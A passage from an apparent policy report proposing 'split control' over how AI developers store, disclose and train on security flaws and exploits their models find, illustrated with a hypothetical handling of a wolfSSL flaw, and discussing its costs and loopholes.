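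Whether an organization hears about a flaw early depends on how it can protect others, how much time it needs, and whether it can keep the information safe. Each participant receives only what its job requires, which might be as little as signs of an attack to look for in network logs or as much as a working proof of concept. The timetable can change if the flaw leaks, attackers exploit it, a public patch reveals it, or the repair stalls. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long the secrecy should last.

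The process covers disclosure but not training. One possible extension follows, which is this report's analysis and not an existing proposal.

| Decision | Who makes it | What limits that party |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The developer for its own scans; the owner for private code | Encrypted storage, access logs and a date for deletion |
| Disclosure | The maintainer or owner | A public deadline, after which the finder may publish |
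| Training | An independent body for open-source findings; the owner for private code | Published rules for each type of record, and audits |

Under split control, for example, Anthropic would have stored the trajectory and exploit for the wolfSSL flaw CVE-2026-5194, with a tag that barred training on them. It would have sent wolfSSL the report and suggested patch on 26 March, as it actually did. wolfSSL's maintainers would then have decided which device manufacturers to warn early and how much to tell them. If they had done nothing, Anthropic could have published after its usual 90 days.

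Around 8 May, after users had 30 days to install the fix, Anthropic could have asked the independent body for permission to train on the records. The body could decide without a copy of the exploit. Its rules might allow the patch, the test and the severity ratings in any model, but the exploit only in a specialist model for vetted users. Software could apply the same rules to the trajectory by separating the steps that built the exploit from those that found and repaired the flaw, and people could check a sample. An auditor could later compare the fingerprints of the restricted files with the lists of files in Anthropic's training runs.

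Under this arrangement, the developer couldn't train on a record until a fix was in use, which would give it a new reason to pay for engineers who write and test patches. But a developer in a hurry might push an overworked maintainer to accept a poor patch, so the maintainer should be able to reject a patch without losing the developer's help.

Split control would be slower than letting one company decide. Nobody could review tens of thousands of findings individually, so the independent body would have to set rules for whole categories and look closely only at unusual cases. It would also need a default for when it misses a deadline. Refusing permission by default protects the data better, but granting it gives the body more reason to work quickly.

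The developer could still cheat, because it runs the model and sees every trajectory before anyone else does. The independent body could refuse permission, but it could not physically stop the developer from copying the trajectories. Moving them to another organization would not prevent this unless the search also ran on computers outside the developer's control.

Split control also covers only the companies that accept it. A developer that refuses could train on its own findings immediately and gain whatever advantage the data provides. Governments could reduce that advantage by requiring companies to follow the rules if they want to take part in programs such as Gold Eagle or sell AI systems to public agencies. The state would then enforce the rules without holding the records. But a government that wants exploits for its own operations may have little interest in enforcing them on its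 suppliers.
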